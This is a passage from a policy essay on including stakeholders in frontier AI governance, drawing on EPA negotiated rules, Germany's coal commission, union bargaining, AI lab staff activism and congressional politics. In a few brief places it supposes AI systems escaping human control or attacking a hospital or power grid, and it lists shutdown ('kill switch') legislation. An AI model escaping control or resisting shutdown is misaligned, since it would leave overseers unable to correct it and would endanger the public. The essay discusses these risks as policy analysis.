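Weaker groups had a worse experience. Among environmental representatives, 41 per cent thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8 per cent of general business representatives. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation. Environmental groups spent far less but reported committing about half of their available resources to it. The differences in spending were not statistically significant. Freeman and Langbein also report a similar gap in influence in ordinary rulemaking, so negotiation may have reproduced the inequality without making it worse.

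The sample probably makes the procedure look better than it is. Only six of the 101 people interviewed came from a negotiation that had failed, and the researchers dropped the bitter farmworker talks because they had trouble locating the participants. They also interviewed nobody the agency had excluded from the negotiations, although 35 per cent of participants said at least one affected interest was missing.

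The survey and the court records are compatible. People who help to write a rule tend to think better of it, and they learn what their opponents want. Their involvement does not reliably speed up rulemaking, and it does little to stop those who had no part in writing the rule from suing. The official who chooses the committee therefore has to identify everyone who could sue, including obscure businesses such as fuel hauliers.

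### Larger collections of cases

Twelve rules from one agency are weak evidence about why some negotiations work and others collapse. *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008) reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies formally brought outside groups into decisions and sought consensus. Many of the cases were American disputes over land, water and wildlife.

Ansell and Gash found that the parties' incentives were particularly important. People bargain seriously when they need each other, but less so when they expect to get what they want from a court or a legislature. Large differences in money and expertise also damage the talks, unless someone helps the weaker groups take part. Parties with a history of conflict can still collaborate if they depend on each other, and early agreement on small matters can build trust. But trust takes time, and Ansell and Gash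 warned that collaboration is a poor choice when an agency has to act quickly. They thought some of this time could be recovered later if the parties helped carry out the decision.

Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and colleagues coded 305 published cases of environmental decisions from Western democracies and found that participation was generally statistically associated with stronger environmental standards, especially when the organisers gave participants real power over the decision. They distinguished several ways participation could help the environment. Environmental groups can argue for stricter standards, and local people can supply facts that officials lack. Discussion can also change minds or uncover a solution that suits both sides. After the decision, people who took part may be more willing to accept it and better able to carry it out.

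As in the peace talks, influence mattered more than attendance, but officials may share power mainly when they already favour a strict standard or when the dispute is mild. The researchers also relied on case studies by other scholars, who may not have chosen typical decisions to write about.

### The German coal commission

In June 2018 the German government set up a commission to propose a date for ending coal power, which then supplied more than a third of the country's electricity. Its 28 voting members came from business federations, the energy industry, trade unions (including the miners' union), mining regions, universities and environmental groups such as Greenpeace and BUND. Three members of parliament from the governing parties had seats that let them speak but not vote, and the opposition parties had no such seats.

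During the talks, the energy company RWE prepared to clear most of what remained of the Hambach Forest to extend a brown coal mine. A court stopped the clearance in October 2018, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated at the forest the next day. The commission's final report described preserving the forest as desirable. The environmental groups had negotiated within the commission while protesters and lawyers applied pressure from outside it.

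On 26 January 2019, after an all-night session, the commission approved its report by 27 votes to 1. The dissenter, Hannelore Wodtke, represented people in the eastern region of Lusatia whose village was still threatened by a mine. The commission proposed closing the last coal plant by 2038, or by 2035 if a later review found this possible. It also recommended about €40 billion for the mining regions over 20 years and compensation for plant owners. The environmental groups voted for the package but put on record that they thought 2038 was too late.

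The commission could only advise, so members who had supported its compromise had no vote on how the government carried it out. In January 2020 the federal government agreed on a timetable with the coal states and the operators, and eight of these former members, including one of the four chairs, publicly accused the government of abandoning the compromise. They had expected lignite plants to close steadily through the 2020s, but the timetable left many closures until late in the decade or the 2030s. The government also let a new hard-coal plant, Datteln 4, start operating against the commission's advice. Parliament passed the phase-out law in July 2020, with 2038 as the final date and €4.35 billion in compensation for the lignite operators.

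Part of the country now has an earlier deadline. The coalition that took office in 2021 wanted to end coal power "ideally" by 2030. In 2022 it agreed with RWE to close the Rhineland lignite plants by 2030, although two units due to close earlier would run longer during the energy crisis. The limit stayed at 2038 in the east, and the coalition that took office in 2025 kept it as the final deadline nationwide, so it has survived two changes of government. The commission deserves some of the credit, because regions that receive billions under a settlement have a reason to defend it. But the European carbon price also made coal less profitable and would have pushed plants towards closure even without the commission.

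### Voluntary standards bodies

The coal commission's work led to a law. Many other bodies that bring companies and campaigners together set voluntary standards instead, such as those for timber, palm oil and factory work. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, examined 40 of these bodies over about a decade. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), it concluded that they had failed as a way to hold companies to account for human rights abuses, but could still help companies and critics learn from each other.

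MSI Integrity found that campaign groups often had seats on the governing boards, but only five of the 40 bodies gave seats to the workers and communities at risk. It also found weak monitoring and few effective ways for victims to get a remedy. A company could therefore improve its reputation by joining, while campaigners spent their time on committees that had little power over it. This is close to formal co-optation, though some campaigners knew the risk and judged it worth taking.

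Companies and standards bodies reasonably answer that many of these schemes exist because governments did not regulate, and that a weak audit of a plantation may be better than none. A finding that abuses continue also does not show how many there would have been without the scheme. But this defence works only if the scheme does not delay a law.

### Which conditions exist for frontier AI

These cases differ in three conditions that affect whether the parties have a reason to compromise.

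| Process | Deadline | If the parties do not agree | What they can share out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated EPA rules | Sometimes, from a law or a court | The agency writes the rule | Mainly the details and timing of the duties |
| German coal commission | End of 2018, missed by less than a month | The government has to choose a date itself | Years of operation and tens of billions of euros |
| Voluntary standards bodies | Usually none | Companies carry on as before | A label and a better reputation |
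| White House Accord | Dates for the companies' own measures | Companies have no legal duty to act | Nothing reserved for outside groups |

The accord most resembles the voluntary bodies, chiefly because the six companies could go on building models if any talks with unions and safety critics collapsed. The outsiders could offer little in exchange for a concession except an end to their criticism. In Europe, by contrast, a developer that rejects the code of practice still has to obey the AI Act.

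A legislature could create a similar fallback by passing a simple rule that takes effect on a fixed date unless the parties agree on a better rule. Its content would largely determine who bargains. Safety critics might prefer to wait for a rule that required a year of outside testing, and developers would prefer to wait for one that required a week. The rule should leave both sides with something to gain from a deal, as a coal plant's owner and an environmental group both had when neither could predict what date the government would choose alone.

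Such a fallback would also limit the harm from delay. If an agency had opened a negotiated rulemaking on 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the accord, and moved at the average speed of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules, it would issue the final rule in July 2029. An ordinary rule would take until October 2029, so including outsiders would not be the cause of the delay. But developers could release several generations of models before either kind of rule was ready. The coal commission finished in about seven months, but parliament took another 17 to pass the law. For a danger that may be close, a provisional rule would have to come first, and negotiators would decide what replaces it.

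Frontier AI companies and their investors spend enormous sums, and a settlement could use some of that money to retrain workers, reduce electricity bills near data centres or pay for experts to advise unions. Germany's payments to mining regions are a fair precedent for all of these. Money is less useful in bargaining with safety critics, but the environmental groups on the coal commission did not want money either. They accepted a later end to coal than they thought right in return for certainty that it would end. Safety critics and developers could similarly bargain over how long outside testing should last or which results should stop a release.

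The coal commission had a further advantage that a commission on frontier AI would lack, because the government had decided before the first meeting that coal power would end, and the members had to agree only on when and how. Developers and the movements that oppose them do not agree on whether anyone should build more capable systems. Long-standing advice to officials is to avoid negotiated rulemaking on subjects that would require a party to give up a fundamental value. An opponent of frontier AI could still help a committee draft rules on reporting incidents or on notice of dismissals without conceding that the technology should exist.

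The members of such a committee would also need protection against what happened to the coal compromise. They could make their support conditional on the main terms and agree beforehand to meet again if the government changed any of them. The government could still change the terms, but it could no longer claim that the members had approved the result.

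## Labour unions

The miners' union had an obvious place on the German coal commission because closing the mines would end its members' jobs. In talks on frontier AI, a union's place depends more on the topic. Unions have long experience of bargaining over machines, which is relevant to how employers use AI. They have said much less about whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon.

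### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, set out eight principles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The federation wants employers to negotiate with unions before introducing AI, and to provide notice, income support and retraining if it replaces anyone. Under the principles, a person should review automated decisions on hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal, and workers should be able to appeal. Developers should get consent from writers and artists, and pay them, before training models on their work. Unions should take part in publicly funded AI research. In June 2026 the federation's convention adopted similar aims for the next five years, including a requirement to bargain over technological change, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

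None of the eight principles deals with loss of control or with weapons. The closest demands are for testing AI systems before and during use, imposing significant penalties on companies for harm, and letting workers override a system in life-or-death situations. These could apply to a frontier model, but they don't specify what a test should look for or which result should stop a release.

European unions have also concentrated on work. Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) wants the state to use "every lever" to steer AI towards good jobs and public services (TUC 2025). A later paper (TUC 2026) appeals to employers' self-interest, citing a Microsoft report that found higher productivity where workers had a say in the design of AI. The European Trade Union Confederation has called since 2022 for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows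 employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) welcomed a promise that more than 70 employers made at the Paris summit to bargain and consult over AI. All four organisations had signed the 2023 letter about the Bletchley summit, which, in the text published by the TUC, called the existential risks of frontier AI "remote".

In its July 2026 resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare and surveillance, and calls for a "tech tax", binding limits on data centres' water and energy use, and a right for workers to refuse unsafe or untested systems. The AFT and the AFL-CIO have also signed a letter to Congress, published by the Economic Policy Institute, with two AI safety campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. Unions and safety critics can evidently support the same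 text without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

### A seat in talks on catastrophic risk

When a danger threatens everyone, unions, like safety critics, have no special claim on grounds of fairness to a role in governance. The TUC represents 5.5 million people, but union members elect their leaders mainly to deal with pay and conditions. A nurse who trusts her union on staffing may disagree with it about the risk of losing control of AI.

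Union members' practical knowledge gives unions a claim to a role in governing frontier AI. If an AI system attacked a hospital or a power grid, or if one they relied on failed, nurses and control-room engineers would have to keep the service running. They know which of the written manual procedures still work. The US National Transportation Safety Board already uses this kind of knowledge in air accident investigations. It lets pilots' and mechanics' unions join an investigation as parties if they can supply technical experts, but excludes lawyers and anyone claiming damages. The unions help establish the facts, and the board alone decides the cause. An agency that investigates AI incidents could admit unions on the same terms.

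This kind of knowledge helps little in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A union might also use its seat to bring the discussion back to jobs, which is a reasonable thing for it to want but would take time from a short meeting about weapons.

Giving a union a vote on safety standards would create a harder problem, because the union could trade that vote for other benefits. For example, a developer might offer to build a data centre with union labour if the union votes for a shorter period of outside testing. The union's leaders would have to choose between jobs for their members and a small reduction in risk for everybody, and members who disliked the choice could remove them.

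Unions have a strong case for taking part when negotiators discuss emergency procedures, incident reporting or protection for whistleblowers, but a weak case for helping to set the limit on what a model may reveal about pathogens, unless their members work in that field. If a safety rule would eliminate jobs, the affected unions should also have a say in who bears the loss, even if they had no part in setting the rule.

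### Bargaining and strikes

The best-known union victory on AI came from the Writers Guild of America, which struck against the Hollywood studios for 148 days from May 2023. Under the contract that followed, AI-written text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. A studio cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI with the studio's consent.

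The contract did not ban studios from using AI. It left open whether studios could train models on writers' scripts, since the Guild only reserved its right to argue that they could not. It ran until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over their protections again after less than three years, by which time the models were much better.

Other entertainment unions built on these terms with mixed results. Film and television actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves in November 2023, after their own strike. Video game performers, whose strike lasted most of a year, won the further right in 2025 to suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company cannot use their digital copies to generate new performances. The Animation Guild did not strike, and its 2024 contract gave members mainly notice and consultation. The unions that struck won more, though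 they may have struck because they expected to win.

Dockworkers had an even stronger position. On 1 October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at 36 ports from Maine to Texas. Two days later the employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and the union suspended the strike until January to negotiate over automation. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side. The agreement, which members ratified in February 2025, kept an existing ban on fully automated equipment. It lets employers bring in partly automated cranes if they protect and add union jobs, and it lasts until September 2030.

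The dockworkers could quickly impose large costs on people outside the dispute, which put pressure on politicians as well as employers. Most office workers cannot do this. An employer may also act before its staff have organised. WiredGov's *Workers and Machines #2*, a reprint of a TUC newsletter, reports that TikTok announced more than 400 redundancies among its London moderators a week before they were due to vote on unionising. The company cited AI and the transfer of work abroad.

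The writers and dockworkers bargained with firms that buy technology, so they gained no say in how frontier AI is developed. Their disputes suggest that unions can shape how AI is used, but are weaker evidence that an agreement on model testing would fail if it excluded unions.

### Legislation and votes

Laws that unions support can also protect workers who are not members. In 2025 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", with union backing. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker, and required them to give notice of automated systems they used in employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He agreed that such systems could harm workers, but objected that the notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools.

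The unions kept pressing Governor Newsom. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) quotes Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, who said in June 2026 that an executive order by Newsom offered "just more research" when workers needed action. In September 2026 he signed a law on automated dismissal. California's governor can veto bills, so the unions needed a text that both Newsom and a majority of the legislature would accept. As a possible presidential candidate, Newsom also had reason to want the unions' support, though it is hard to know from outside how far this affected his decision.

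Unions are trying the same approach nationally. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said in April 2026 that limits on AI would be a key issue for unions in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). The June convention also made support for collective bargaining a condition of union endorsements. The federation's approval can move Democratic votes in Congress, as the 2019 trade deal showed. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports that workers trust unions more than either party to press for AI policies that protect them, although the data come from the federation itself.

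Unions disagree about what to ask for. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, two prominent left-wing members of Congress, support a moratorium on new data centres. Axios reports that building unions oppose it because their members would lose well-paid work, while the American Federation of Teachers wants strict limits on data centres. If a government gave "labour" a single seat, it would leave the unions to settle this argument in private, and the building unions might win without anyone else hearing the teachers' case.

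### Whether unions protect members at others' expense

Economists have long objected that unions protect people who already have jobs but raise prices for consumers and make it harder for outsiders to find work. Rob Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech industry group, applied this objection to AI in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He argued that machines that replace workers have often made societies richer, and that the AFL-CIO's proposed limits would slow wage and economic growth. He wanted unions to press for better programmes for displaced workers instead.

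The ports agreement illustrates his point. If its ban on full automation keeps American ports less efficient, importers and their customers pay for it, though they had no part in the talks and each loses too little to organise against the agreement. Some demands also benefit unions as organisations. For example, the AFL-CIO's principles recommend union-centred retraining programmes, and unions run a large network of training centres.

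Seth Harris, a former labour official in the Obama and Biden administrations, replied in the same article that it is reasonable to try to reduce the risks to workers even though nobody knows how AI will affect jobs. Another reply is that although higher productivity makes a country richer on average, a translator who loses her income may never share in the gains, and programmes for displaced workers may not exist when she needs them. Unions also campaign for laws that cover non-members, as they did in California.

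The objection is stronger against some union demands than others. A guarantee of particular jobs helps a few people and burdens many, but a right to appeal against an automated dismissal helps any worker and burdens other people little. Officials can judge each demand by who would benefit and who would lose, and they can also hear from consumers and people out of work. The objection doesn't justify excluding unions while including companies, which pursue their owners' interests at least as openly.

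### Workers on German company boards

Critics also fear that owners will invest less if workers have formal power over a company, because the workers could claim the returns as higher wages once the owners have spent the money. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The best test of it is *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021), a study of a change in German company law.

Before August 1994, German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A reform abolished this duty for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most that already existed. Two similar firms could have different boards for decades because one had incorporated a few months before the reform and the other just after it.

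Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared firms founded before and after the rules on board seats for workers changed. Firms founded at different times may differ for other reasons, so the researchers also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. They found that these seats did not raise wages, but did raise investment and the share of income that went to capital.

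The workers held only a third of the seats, so shareholders could outvote them. German employees also have works councils and, in many industries, collective agreements, so a few worker directors may have little to add. The study therefore gives little support to a company's claim that staff directors would deter investors, or to a union's expectation that a minority of seats would raise pay. A board on which workers held half the seats might behave differently.

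The study did not measure whether worker directors make a product safer or delay its release, the effects that would matter most at an AI company. It also did not cover firms like the leading AI developers, where many employees own valuable shares and a single decision about a model could affect people worldwide. The rise in investment would not reassure a safety critic, since more investment could mean faster development.

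### Employees of AI laboratories

People who build frontier models have more power than most other workers because they see problems before outsiders do and would be hard to replace. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely cites pay packages of up to a billion dollars as a sign of what companies will spend to keep researchers. He argues that this power will not last, because researchers are trying to automate their own work and would lose their leverage before everyone else does.

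In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they wanted to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using Google's AI. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini.

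The size of their support is uncertain. Ninety-eight per cent of voters backed the request, but only CWU members had voted, not the staff in general (Fortune, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the campaign, reported that a ballot of some 1,200 employees was due soon. Organisers can lose a ballot even after a long campaign. At the games company Rockstar, 75.3 per cent of voters in Britain rejected a union in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent (LBC, *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*).

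Winning the ballot would not secure the staff's main demands. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday", but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. Under British law, a union that wins recognition through the compulsory procedure can normally insist on bargaining over only those three subjects, and Steinhorn reports that management now relies on this limit. The law on strikes is somewhat broader because it protects disputes mainly about working conditions or duties. It might cover a strike for a contractual right to refuse military projects, but a strike to stop Google from selling to an army could look like a political protest and lose that protection.

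Google's staff have had mixed success in opposing military work. Protests led the company to leave Project Maven, an American military AI programme, in 2019, according to Computer Weekly. The programme continued without Google and has reportedly helped to choose targets in the war with Iran. More than 600 employees opposed Google's recent agreement on classified military work, but the company went ahead. OpenAI, Microsoft and others made similar agreements, so a refusal by DeepMind's staff alone might only send the work to a competitor.

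These demands concern how customers use AI. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 and said the staff should have gone on strike, thinks attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid blame for their current choices (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). One of Steinhorn's sources at DeepMind believes that laboratory staff in the United States worry more about the threat to humanity. Other workers have ordinary workplace complaints. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's use of data from their computers to train AI.

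Laboratory staff also share in their companies' profits, usually through stock, so a researcher who delays a release may reduce the value of her own savings. The clearest warning comes from OpenAI, whose board was supposed to restrain the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. In the most effective collective action by staff at any AI laboratory, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Many employees may have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse, but they were also waiting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

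Proposals for worker voice need to distinguish the power to disclose a danger from the power to decide what the company does. Employees need protection before they can disclose much. In a 2024 open letter reported by Computer Weekly, current and former AI company employees wrote that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's contracts barred staff for life from disparaging the company, and that the company is looking to amend them after Liguori made her contract public. Open letters offer even less protection and may not express a view independent of management. More than 1,100 tech workers called for a global effort to pace AI in July 2026, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive (Allwork.Space, 2026).

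A conference at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026 discussed worker voice in AI laboratories. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, hosted it, and institutes at Oxford and Harvard convened it. Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) lists 100 invitation-only places for policymakers, laboratory staff, unions and scholars. The speakers included John Chadfield of the CWU and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which researches AI policy. Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, was to speak in a closing session centred on a public pledge. A pledge could put pressure on companies but, like the White House Accord, would not be legally binding.

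One of the organisers, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, has long argued for a much stronger model, in which a company would have one chamber elected by its investors and another by its workers, and major decisions would need a majority in both. Staff at an AI laboratory could then block the release of a model they thought unsafe. At OpenAI in 2023, they could also have blocked the dismissal of a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. The workers' chamber would restrain the investors' chamber only where staff and investors had different interests, and owning shares brings the staff's interests closer to the investors'.

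Narrower rights would avoid much of this difficulty. The accord already requires each company to form an internal team that checks its safety controls. A law could forbid companies to dismiss or demote members of that team for reporting a fault, and allow those members to report directly to the outside auditor or a regulator. It could also give every employee the right to refuse work on a system that had failed a required test. One employee could use either right without persuading hundreds of colleagues who own shares, and both rights would still apply if automation made researchers easy to replace.

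## Opposition parties

An opposition party may soon be the government, whereas unions and laboratory staff have to persuade a government to act. This is a reason to consult the opposition, separate from fairness or expertise. A policy that one president or prime minister makes alone lasts only as long as their successors want it, and voters are likely to change governments during the years that rules for frontier AI have to cover. Rules meant to last therefore need some consent from the party out of power.

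The premise that AI rules must survive a change of government holds for some rules better than others. An American president can win only two four-year terms, and Britain must hold a general election at least every five years. A treaty on model testing, or a regulator that needs years to train its staff, would have to outlast several governments. But a rule about the models that companies will release next spring could have most of its effect before the next election.

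An executive order lasts only as long as later presidents want it, but a law can outlast their support. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, in 2010 without a single Republican vote. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2017 and still failed to repeal it, partly because millions of people had insurance through it by then. A law can therefore survive without the opposition's consent if enough voters would miss it. Rules on testing AI models would have less of this protection, because people seldom know when a test has prevented harm to them.

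### What new governments kept

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety data on their most advanced models with the federal government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Trump did not need Congress to repeal the order because Biden had issued it without legislation.

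In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick attacked earlier "censorship and regulations", but according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main role was much the same. It would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with developers. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, saw a larger change, from a mission that included academics and civil society to one centred on industry and national security. Both accounts can be right, since a new government may keep an institution's technical work but lose interest in the outsiders who used to take part.

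A week before the UK's Bletchley summit, Labour's shadow technology minister, Alex Davies-Jones, said that the Conservative government had told her party nothing about the preparations. "We're being left in the dark," she told PoliticsHome (*Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*). Neither Peter Kyle, who led for Labour on technology, nor anyone else on the party's front bench had been invited. However, Kyle was due to speak at a separate fringe event and was meeting many of the summit's attendees.

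Labour won the July 2024 election, and Kyle became technology secretary. He kept the AI Safety Institute that the Conservatives had launched at the time of the summit. In February 2025 he renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. The new government shelved a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had set aside no money for it. It revived the project in 2025.

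Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A law to do this was supposed to be the party's main departure from Conservative policy. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill, and ministers had still not introduced one by autumn 2026. They reportedly delayed it partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

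Leaving Labour out therefore did the institute no visible harm. Davies-Jones had said that the risks under discussion should not be "party political", so Labour had little reason to undo the work. Labour's later inaction also shows a risk of bargaining with an opposition party. If a developer had made concessions to Kyle in 2023 because it feared a strict law, it would have made them to guard against a law that did not follow.

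### The accord and the new Congress

On 3 November 2026, five weeks after Trump signed the White House Accord, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Before the election, Republicans had held majorities of 53 to 47 in the Senate and 218 to 212 in the House (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). By 1 December, Democrats led by 56 to 44 in the next Senate and by at least 259 to 173 in the next House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

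From 3 January 2027 the new majority can summon witnesses and demand documents, but it cannot cancel the accord, which is between the companies and the president. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the promises of the majority's members. Many concern Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord. Huang resigned in November during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Some Republicans want answers too. Senator John Curtis asked who in the government had advised the board.

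At least two other signatories may face inquiries. The New Republic's *Democrats Put Tech Giants That Courted Trump at the Top of Target List*, citing the Washington Post, names Meta and Elon Musk's companies among the likely first targets. House Democrats are looking into Meta's demands that local governments sign secrecy agreements about data centres. Lawyers writing in National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* expect that if the administration refuses to hand over documents, investigators may turn to companies, which risk more by refusing. A House committee could, for example, subpoena the reports that the accord's auditors give to company boards. Firms that made their deal with one party therefore have their own reason to want the other party's agreement next time.

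Changing the law will be harder for the Democrats than investigating. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Until January 2029, Democrats need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to enact a law.

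Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan had written together. It would require independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers, and it would stop states from adding new duties on the same subjects.

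On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep stricter rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her outline could be an opening position, since the Democrats can ask for more now that they are about to control the House. But if Obernolte leaves and no other Republicans replace him, the stricter text will probably fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

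Obernolte is also one of several possible partners, because the Democrats disagree among themselves about what to ask for. The table compares some of their proposals, using Crowell & Moring's survey, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

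| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
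| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced development until a new federal department has staff and safety rules |

A president seeking the opposition's consent would have trouble knowing whom to ask. Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, but his bill would only make it possible to interrupt work that Casar's bill would halt. Jeffries has not ruled out a special committee on AI, which could give the party one place to negotiate. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

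On 19 November, some members of both parties launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that cannot pass laws but plans to endorse cross-party bills and arrange briefings after serious AI incidents. Its co-chairs are two Democrats and one Republican (Office of Representative George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans, a number that Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Trahan, Obernolte and Casar all joined. The group is broad enough to advance a compromise between the parties, but its members may agree on little beyond the need for better information.

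Even that information may be in doubt. The federal testing centre, now called CAISSI after "Super Intelligence" was added to its name, belongs to the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two anonymous former officials as saying that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

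The centre has also had no permanent director for months and has stopped publishing its research. Democrats who cannot see its findings have little reason to trust them, and a future Democratic president might replace the staff along with the policy. Regular reports to the leaders of both parties in Congress would reduce that risk without giving the opposition any control over the tests.

### The Iran nuclear deal

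Arms control provides longer experience of what happens to agreements when power changes hands. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty, so he did not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. That March, during the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

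Congress did get a chance to reject the deal. That September, 58 senators, including every Republican and four Democrats, voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal took effect even though most senators opposed it. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. In 2019 Iran began to exceed them.

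The letter was right about the law, but the lack of Republican support does not fully explain why Trump left the deal. Republicans also objected to its substance, including that some limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles, and Trump had made opposition to it a campaign theme. He still stayed in the deal for more than 15 months while senior advisers urged him not to leave, and another Republican president might have followed their advice for longer.

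It is not clear that Obama had a better option. A treaty would have needed the votes of at least 21 Republican senators even if every Democrat had supported it, and the terms that could have won them over might have driven Iran away. A deal that limited enrichment for about three years may have been better than a failed attempt at a treaty. AI negotiators could face the same choice, and if they settle for a deal that isn't a treaty, they should plan for the possibility that a later government will withdraw.

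### The Senate Arms Control Observer Group

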